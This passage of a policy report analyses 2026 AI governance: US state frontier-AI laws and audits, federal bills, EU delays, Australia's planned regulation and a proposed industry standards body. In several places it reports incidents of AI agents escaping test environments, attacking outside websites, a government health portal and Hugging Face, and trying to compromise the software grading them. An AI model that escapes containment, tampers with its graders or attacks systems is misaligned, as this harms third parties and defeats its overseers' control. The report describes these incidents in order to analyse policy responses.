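Illinois restored the audits, requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework but does not assess the framework's quality.

The largest fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue (about $1.4 million) for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. In the worked model, a $1 million sanction, *F*, cannot deter a violation that gains the company more than that, even if the state is certain to catch it. The laws therefore rely mostly on bad publicity to deter violations.

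Fining companies for breaking their own promises also rewards vague promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that an auditor cannot audit a statement such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that promises a particular test by a particular date takes a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. The laws do specify which topics a framework must cover, and they require a developer to publish its reasons for any material change. But vagueness is still a danger, since Anthropic already keeps a separate, less detailed document for California.

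### Auditors with work to lose

Auditing companies ought to be among the strongest defenders of these laws, and in California one prospective auditor began lobbying before a market for audits existed. In 2025 an organisation called Fathom sponsored SB 813, a bill to let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce and a lawyers' group, the Consumer Attorneys of California, opposed the bill.

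The version that passed in 2026 is much less generous to developers. Audits remain voluntary, and a court may consider one but need not treat it as decisive. Fathom still sponsored the bill, and Eticas, an algorithm-auditing firm, registered its support, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee's amendments reserved a seat for an accountant on the commission that would write the auditing standards. Newsom signed the bill in September together with AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

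BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was building a system to govern auditors before deciding where it needed them. It warned that this could create an expectation that companies use a state-approved verifier. That warning was in effect a prediction of policy feedback, and it was probably correct.

Audits have already become easier to require because auditors exist. Legislators had dropped audit clauses from SB 53 and at least two other California bills. Trade associations had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed standards and too few resources. They argued something similar in Illinois, where the Senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said legislators kept the clause because small specialist firms and large accounting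 firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Later amendments set out who could qualify as an auditor.

This is good evidence that an earlier market for voluntary testing made a legal duty more acceptable, but it does not show that auditors fought for the duty. News accounts of the Illinois hearings name Secure AI, a non-profit, as the main outside defender of the clause and mention no testimony from audit firms.

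Auditors also have more reason to want audits than to want them to be strict. Suppose ten developers each have to hire an auditor, and five firms share the work equally. Each firm would have two clients, so a firm that offended one could lose half its income. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November a panel advising Newsom suggested that state officials might assign auditors to developers. That would weaken the pressure considerably, because auditors could no longer win clients by being lenient.

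### Developers that already comply

OpenAI had concerns about SB 53 in 2025, but in May 2026 it testified in favour of Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic supported both. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, both companies would have preferred national rules, and OpenAI described the matching state laws as a route to them, calling this "reverse federalism". On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to satisfy all three states.

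OpenAI is more likely to have supported the Illinois law because it wanted the states to copy one another than because it already complied with California's law and wanted to bind its rivals. A company that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it in Illinois if the two laws are similar, but would have to start again if they were very different. The Illinois law bound hardly any new developers because, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* points out, California's law already reached every large developer whose models Californians could use. If OpenAI did want the states' laws to match, California's SB 53 gave it a reason to support more laws like it, though a change in OpenAI's political strategy could explain its conduct equally well.

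The audit clause is a somewhat better test because it adds a cost that California does not impose. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it. TechNet, a technology trade association, kept objecting that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But the cost to developers is modest and does not begin until 2028. Anthropic also asked for amendments, and the final changes included protection for companies' confidential information.

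Illinois also designed its law to influence any federal one. All three states can let developers follow equivalent federal rules in place of some state duties, but Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits. A developer that wants to follow a single set of rules therefore has a reason to ask Congress to require audits. Congress could still deliberately override the state laws without requiring audits.

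The laws have also created opponents. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, told Illinois senators that small companies would spend scarce money on lawyers and lobbyists. The revenue threshold exempts most startups from audits at present, but Kudon thinks $500 million will soon be an ordinary amount for an AI company, and that companies adapting other developers' models could cross the computing threshold (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the thresholds stay where they are, the laws will probably cover many more unwilling companies.

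### Officials and the missing incident reports

New laws create jobs for the people who enforce them. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to require eight extra staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new funding. New York and Illinois will instead charge large developers a share of the cost of oversight. This should make their offices' funding harder to cut than that of the American testing centre, whose budget depends on politicians who may dislike its work. Like INPO's fees, these come from the supervised companies, but a developer cannot avoid them by giving up membership.

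Officials have taken some part in shaping the laws. The Illinois emergency management agency, which will receive incident reports and collect the fees, asked for some of the amendments to SB 315. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The lawsuit is evidence that officials want to act against developers, but weaker evidence that SB 53 is the reason.

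Experts also move between developers and the bodies that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists contributors who have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind the law, now works at Anthropic. These moves spread useful knowledge, but they also create the kind of dependence on industry that Pierson described as a route to capture.

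Incident reports might in time make the public a fourth group of defenders. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. But the law's reporting rules did badly in their first important test, in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires reports only of more extreme events, such as those that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The public therefore learned about these attacks without help from the reporting rules.

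The public will learn of even reportable incidents only through anonymous yearly summaries. People cannot have come to rely on these summaries yet, because the first are due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Washington, campaign money and weak public pressure

Federal politicians have tried to stop the states since before SB 53 passed. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and sought a uniform national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it absurd for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do the same. KPMG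 (2026) warned in August that federal action could still override the state laws, and that it was unclear how far the laws' provisions for deferring to federal rules would protect them.

Some of California's ideas have reached Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. Like California's SB 813, it includes licensed verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed one to audit them twice a year. No state yet requires audits that often.

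By early December Congress had three other major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
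- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause.

These bills would protect the state laws, but they would not give developers the single national standard that made those laws attractive to OpenAI. If Congress adds federal rules and leaves the state laws in place, some of the industry's support for state legislation may fade.

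AI companies and investors have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This is the clearest case of a developer spending heavily to defend regulation. However, Anthropic had argued for outside testing since 2024, so the gift does not show that the state laws gave it a reason to defend regulation.

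A company can support a mild state law in Illinois and still prefer that the federal government not regulate it. In September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed industry self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Voters have been a weak counterweight. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written before the incidents of 2026, Leicht argued that people tell pollsters they want AI safety rules but rarely make them a priority, so politicians gain little by passing them. In April 2026, Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* still found little organised political support for mandates and recommended tax credits and government purchasing as a more realistic start. Arbel expected these incentives to produce testing methods that later mandates could use. California's voluntary audits similarly rely on an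 incentive, since an audit may help a company in court.

SB 53 still had some organised support. The legislature's records list 48 supporters and 8 opponents. The supporters included three labour organisations, the California Democratic Party and many AI safety groups. Few had money at stake, though the University of California was a partial exception because the bill started the planning for a public computing cluster that the university might run. All eight opponents were business or industry groups. Leicht had advised safety advocates to stay out of state fights, partly because he feared that unpopular bills would damage their cause. The unanimous House vote in Illinois suggests that he was too pessimistic about narrow bills, perhaps because such bills cost so little.

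### Why Europe delayed its rules

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 but set later dates for most of its duties. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. The strictest of these rules cover models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

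In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay itself, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The US government had also pressed Europe to loosen its digital rules. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of changes, which they saw as a retreat on digital rights.

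A voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models an accepted way to comply with the rules. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed. Signatories could expect simpler dealings with the Commission, which said it would focus on whether they kept to the code.

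A rule cannot build much support before it applies. In early 2026 few companies had paid to comply with the EU's high-risk rules, so most gained from waiting and few would lose an advantage if competitors got more time. The rules would also have created less work for outside assessors than their breadth suggests. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, notes that the EU system relies on manufacturers' own declarations of conformity, whereas the Great American AI Act would require an independent assessment.

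Other explanations are possible. The high-risk rules affect a great many ordinary businesses, while the rules for the most capable models affect a few wealthy developers that already had safety frameworks. The missing standards were also a real problem. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for a pause, so a signature may prove little.

The European delay is still a warning for Illinois, whose audit requirement will start 18 months after the governor signed the law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the interval as time for auditors and developers to prepare. That seems sensible, but opponents can use the same 18 months to argue that nobody is ready.

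### Do incidents do the work instead?

A sceptic could argue that laws like these do almost nothing to build their own support, and that politicians act when something goes wrong. Australia is a useful test because it had no frontier AI law and no established AI audit industry to defend one. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

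On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan. Companies that want to operate frontier models in Australia would have to secure them, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly, and respond as standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

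The plan supports the sceptic on one important point, that a government can decide to regulate even when no earlier regime has built a constituency for it. Australia may have found the decision easier than California did because the leading developers are foreign and their compliance costs would fall mostly abroad.

The intrusion made the plan urgent, but much of its content came from earlier institutions. A parliamentary committee had recommended each of the six duties in a letter dated 12 October, and most of them resemble duties already in force in California or Europe. The regulator would also draw on the expertise of Australia's existing AI Safety Institute.

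California changed direction in a similar way. In September 2026, after the hackings and a public warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, Newsom ordered officials to study several measures from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. On 18 November he released recommendations for compulsory independent testing, an emergency power to shut models down, and limits on the use of AI to develop AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wanted to cut the reporting deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Most of the urgency clearly came from the incidents, but officials also had an existing scheme to speed up, because Newsom had signed the registration scheme for auditors nine days before his order.

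Not every law requires an incident, since California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before these hackings. The evidence suggests that incidents make strict proposals possible and existing institutions make them easier to carry out. Neither Australia nor California has shown whether support for the stricter proposals will last through a year without incidents. Australia had not published a bill when it announced its plan, so it had not yet settled which companies the law would cover or how large the penalties would be.

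Australia also has to decide how to treat companies that report their own mistakes. The parliamentary committee wanted to limit the government's use of information against a company that volunteered it. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not promised them. As with Anthropic's old commitment to pause, harsh consequences for candour could lead companies to disclose less. But too much protection would let a careless company escape punishment by confessing.

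### The four questions

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? Auditors did, because the laws create work for them. Developers that already had safety frameworks gained from similar laws in different states, and state officials gained staff, fees and powers. The public has gained little from incident reporting so far.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? The demand for auditors and for matching state laws came partly from the laws themselves. The push for emergency shutdowns and compulsory testing came mainly from the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's support for regulation predates all three state laws.

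3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? Nobody knows for the American laws, which have cost large developers very little. New York weakened its law before it took effect, and Europe postponed its high-risk rules before companies had to comply. Illinois's audits will be a better test from 2028, especially if an auditor reports that an important developer has broken its framework.

4. Who had no stake? Startups expected costs and no benefit. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law, so they depend on an attorney general to act for them. Developers that stayed out of the European code still have to obey the AI Act, but they have no reason to defend the code.

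## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Legislatures can bind unwilling companies, but they move slowly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a quicker route. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they were planning in September 2026 to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

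### What the companies are planning

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release and set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that CAISSI, the government's testing centre, had the resources to test models thoroughly.

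The group sought leaders from both political parties. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its lists, according to 李's Chinese-language account of the same story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

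OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The details come from unnamed people, and the body appears not to have launched by early December. Outsiders therefore don't know who could join, how members would vote or what would happen to a member that broke the rules. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

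### How the government dropped out

The original idea included the government. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

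Hassabis's version of the body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whoever made it. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write secret tests of its own, so developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger seemed serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

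Demis Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year and told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency under the SEC. The White House also drafted an executive order for a public-private body.

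The draft order then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan reports only that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg had also reportedly advised Trump against the idea by phone. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. This in effect gave Meta and Nvidia a veto, since there could be no consensus while they objected.

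Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external audit and oversight by its board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own standards, the Accord will do little to make their results comparable, though SAFA could still do so.

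### Amodei's call for a slower pace

The three companies were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive gave them a more ambitious task. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow improvements to their models' capabilities, partly because AI had begun to help build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

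The other was an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the software grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

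Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

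Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Musk also suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that developers already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

These endorsements are weak evidence that anyone would slow down, because a chief executive can sincerely want the whole industry to go more slowly and still refuse to go first. OpenAI canceled a model's release over safety concerns at the end of September, which is better evidence of restraint. But the cancellation also gives some support to Zuckerberg's view, because it suggests that a company may hold back a dangerous product without any agreement with its rivals. His view is harder to defend when a developer thinks its model is safe enough and everyone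 else thinks it is too dangerous.

### How the new body could build support

SAFA's most obvious allies would be buyers, like the hospitals and banks in the example of the three companies. A hospital can more easily ask whether two models passed the same test than compare the developers' descriptions of their own safety work. Nobody knows yet whether buyers would care about the test results, and most have more reason to worry about a model that leaks patients' records than about one that could help design a virus.

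The demand for qualified auditors is more certain, since Illinois's law and the Accord both call for audits. Officials and developers need a way to decide which auditors are competent. If lawmakers or insurers adopted SAFA's qualifications, auditors would have to earn them and would then have a reason to defend SAFA.

Common definitions could also make promises harder to evade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. SAFA could settle disputes about what a framework requires, such as OpenAI's in February, if its members agreed in advance to accept its rulings.

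The greatest benefit may be that developers would be more confident about what their rivals are doing. Suppose a developer will hold back only if it expects all five of its main rivals to do the same. If it is 80% confident that each will, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five will is 33%. If inspections raised its confidence in each rival to 95%, the chance would be 77%. Inspections could also give Anthropic the evidence it needs to act on its promise to match its rivals' safeguards.

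Evaluators working inside the companies could supply such evidence, because they would see how developers train models as well as the finished products. Amodei reported that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. But if only Anthropic admits them, its rivals learn how it behaves without revealing anything about themselves. For the companies to reassure each other, the other developers would have to admit evaluators too, and somebody would have to make the findings comparable.

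The staff would have a stake too. Hassabis wanted enough funding to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion a year, and a tenth of that would be 13 times what the American government gives its testing centre. People who had spent years developing SAFA's tests would presumably want developers to keep using them, as INPO's inspectors did with theirs. But testers who hoped to work for a member one day would have a reason not to offend it.

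### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

FINRA does not have to persuade brokerage firms to join, because they cannot trade securities unless they are members (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's major rules, can reverse minor rule changes within 60 days of their taking effect, and requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and, if they lose, to a federal court.

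If sanctions in the worked model included expulsion, a sanctioned cheat would also lose its membership, worth 0.48, and the compliance margin would rise from 0.19 to 0.40. The margin for joining would fall only from 0.19 to 0.16, because an honest member sanctioned by mistake would lose more. A broker that FINRA bars loses its whole business, but a developer that SAFA expelled could go on selling its models. Expulsion would therefore hurt a developer only if buyers, insurers or courts had come to care about membership.

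Even with these powers, self-regulation in finance has sometimes failed badly. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. At a 25-cent gap, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back lost $250 instead of $125. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped this. Thomas reports that the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. SAFA would have no regulator like the SEC above it to step in if its members benefited from an arrangement at their customers' expense.

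### Companies that do not want it

Meta opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta has little reason to support the plan. SAFA would probably leave it out of the first round of evaluations, so it would avoid a cost that its rivals paid. If its models later reached the threshold, it would face standards that its competitors had written.

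Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models, so it could well sell fewer if they slowed down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" and thanked Trump for "seeing through" them. Better tests are unlikely to persuade him because of his commercial interest, though that interest does not make him wrong.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but says the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests they protect. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, also worry about a standard that expects them to filter users' requests or withdraw a faulty model. They can do neither once they have released a model, so such a standard would suit companies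 that keep their models on their own computers. Hassabis would have given open-source developers a voice on the board, but the accounts of SAFA don't include such seats.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies and benefit established ones such as Anthropic. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. That contract seems to give Accenture a much stronger reason for leniency than METR has from its indirect link to Anthropic through a donor.

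In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf does not think he should be trusted to decide how fast every company develops AI.

The defenders have a fairly good answer on cost, because a rule can exempt small companies. Testing that costs $20 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. In a reply archived by The Code, Anthropic's side says that the company's proposals exempt small companies, and that its preferred limits on pace would hold back only the best models and let others catch up. Thomas adds that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance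 would hardly keep anyone out.

These replies do not address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. A small company has no vote while it is exempt, and by the time it reaches the threshold, its larger rivals will have chosen the tests. Those rivals could favour safeguards they already have, or move the threshold just as a competitor approached it. The companies that most need watching might also stay out of SAFA, the opposite of Responsible Care's adverse selection, and cite the founders' self-interest as their reason.

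### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a promise to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing protections for joint research would only partly shield the companies. Felstead (2026) had raised the same problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic brought up the idea of a coordinated pause.

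The risk is probably lower for agreements that leave each company free to build and sell as it likes, such as a shared method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, than for a joint limit on how quickly their models may improve. Most of SAFA's planned work falls into the lower-risk category, but Amodei's second step does not, and neither does the slowdown that Hassabis thought a standards body might have to coordinate.

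Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could discuss joint limits on pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". His concern is reasonable because leading companies could profit from a slowdown that kept their rivals behind and lowered their own computing costs, even if it also made the public safer. An exemption would be easier to defend if a public agency had to approve each agreement and could cancel it.

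### Compulsory membership under supervision

Thomas proposes a similar arrangement. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory body. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The body would write the detailed rules and update its tests quickly. If a developer released a model without completing the required tests, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, and could go to court if the body failed to act.

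This would remove the advantage of staying out and give rivals a legal way to coordinate. But while FINRA has thousands of members, an AI equivalent might have a dozen, all rich and politically influential. Thomas acknowledges that this concentrates power, and he wants strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks officials could watch a dozen companies far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. That seems right as long as the officials want to watch them, but the recent history of the American testing centre suggests that they may not.

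Amodei also prefers legislation to voluntary agreement, because a law would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, was more hesitant. He said that Congress was less qualified than the developers to understand the details, and that the developers had reached no consensus. If politicians wait for companies to agree, a company that dislikes regulation can prevent it by continuing to disagree. SAFA might help break this deadlock by producing tests that a later law could adopt, much as having auditors already in place made it easier for Illinois to require audits. But it might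 also let politicians claim that the industry has the problem under control.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has done since 2023

The Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body, gives some idea of what voluntary cooperation can achieve. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it by April 2026, so it probably covers more developers than SAFA would at first.

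The Frontier Model Forum aims to identify good practice and support standards, advance research, and help companies and governments share information. It set up a research fund of more than $10 million in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This work is useful, and it shows that competitors can cooperate on safety without a disaster forcing them to. But these activities require very little of a company, which may be why nearly all the companies were willing to join.

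The Forum has not become a regulator. Thomas points out that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, or settle the arguments over whether OpenAI and Google had followed their own frameworks. Three of its four founders are now planning another body, so they presumably do not think the Forum is enough. Nobody seems to have measured whether membership makes developers behave more safely, and only one major developer is outside the Forum for comparison.

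According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that SAFA would do better, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public worry. The Forum has never had the power to publish a failed test or delay a release. Whether the founders let SAFA do either will help show if it is more than a response to that worry.

### The four questions

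1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? Nobody has yet, because SAFA has no rules. If it launches, its most likely defenders are its own staff, the auditors it approves and the three founders, whose existing practices would probably become the standard.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? So far everything has come from outside. Hassabis proposed the body because he thought competition was outpacing the understanding of AI, and the Hugging Face incident and the stalled executive order then made the companies' own plan more urgent. SAFA would start to supply reasons of its own only when buyers, insurers or lawmakers began to rely on its work.

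3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? There has been no costly moment. The Frontier Model Forum has lasted for three years, but it has never asked a member to give up anything as valuable as a release date.

4. Who had no stake? Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and the developers of open models all had reasons to oppose the plan or distrust it, and two of them had the president's ear. The people whom a dangerous model might harm would have no say either, unless the founders gave them seats on the board. Chinese developers were no part of the plan, and a private American body would have no way to make them slow down.

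## Agreements between states with different stakes

Bringing Chinese developers into a safety regime would require their government's consent. States have begun to make agreements about advanced AI, though few oblige a government to give anything up. One of the longest-running agreements is among the public bodies that test AI models.

### The network of testing bodies

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

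The members have tested AI models together, partly to learn how to test them well. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists three exercises, the first held in San Francisco when the network began. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which checked whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks, and the network published the results in July 2025.

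The main lesson the Commission draws from the third exercise is that small changes in the design of a test can greatly change its result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 10%, while an institute that allows ten would find that the model gets in 65% of the time. Two governments could then disagree about whether the same model was dangerous without either having made a mistake.

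AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the principles the members had agreed on by the end of 2025. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or on whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm.

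### Dropping the word safety

Political support for this work had weakened by then. The 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, did not include the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The British and American institutes had both changed their names, and the American one had the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

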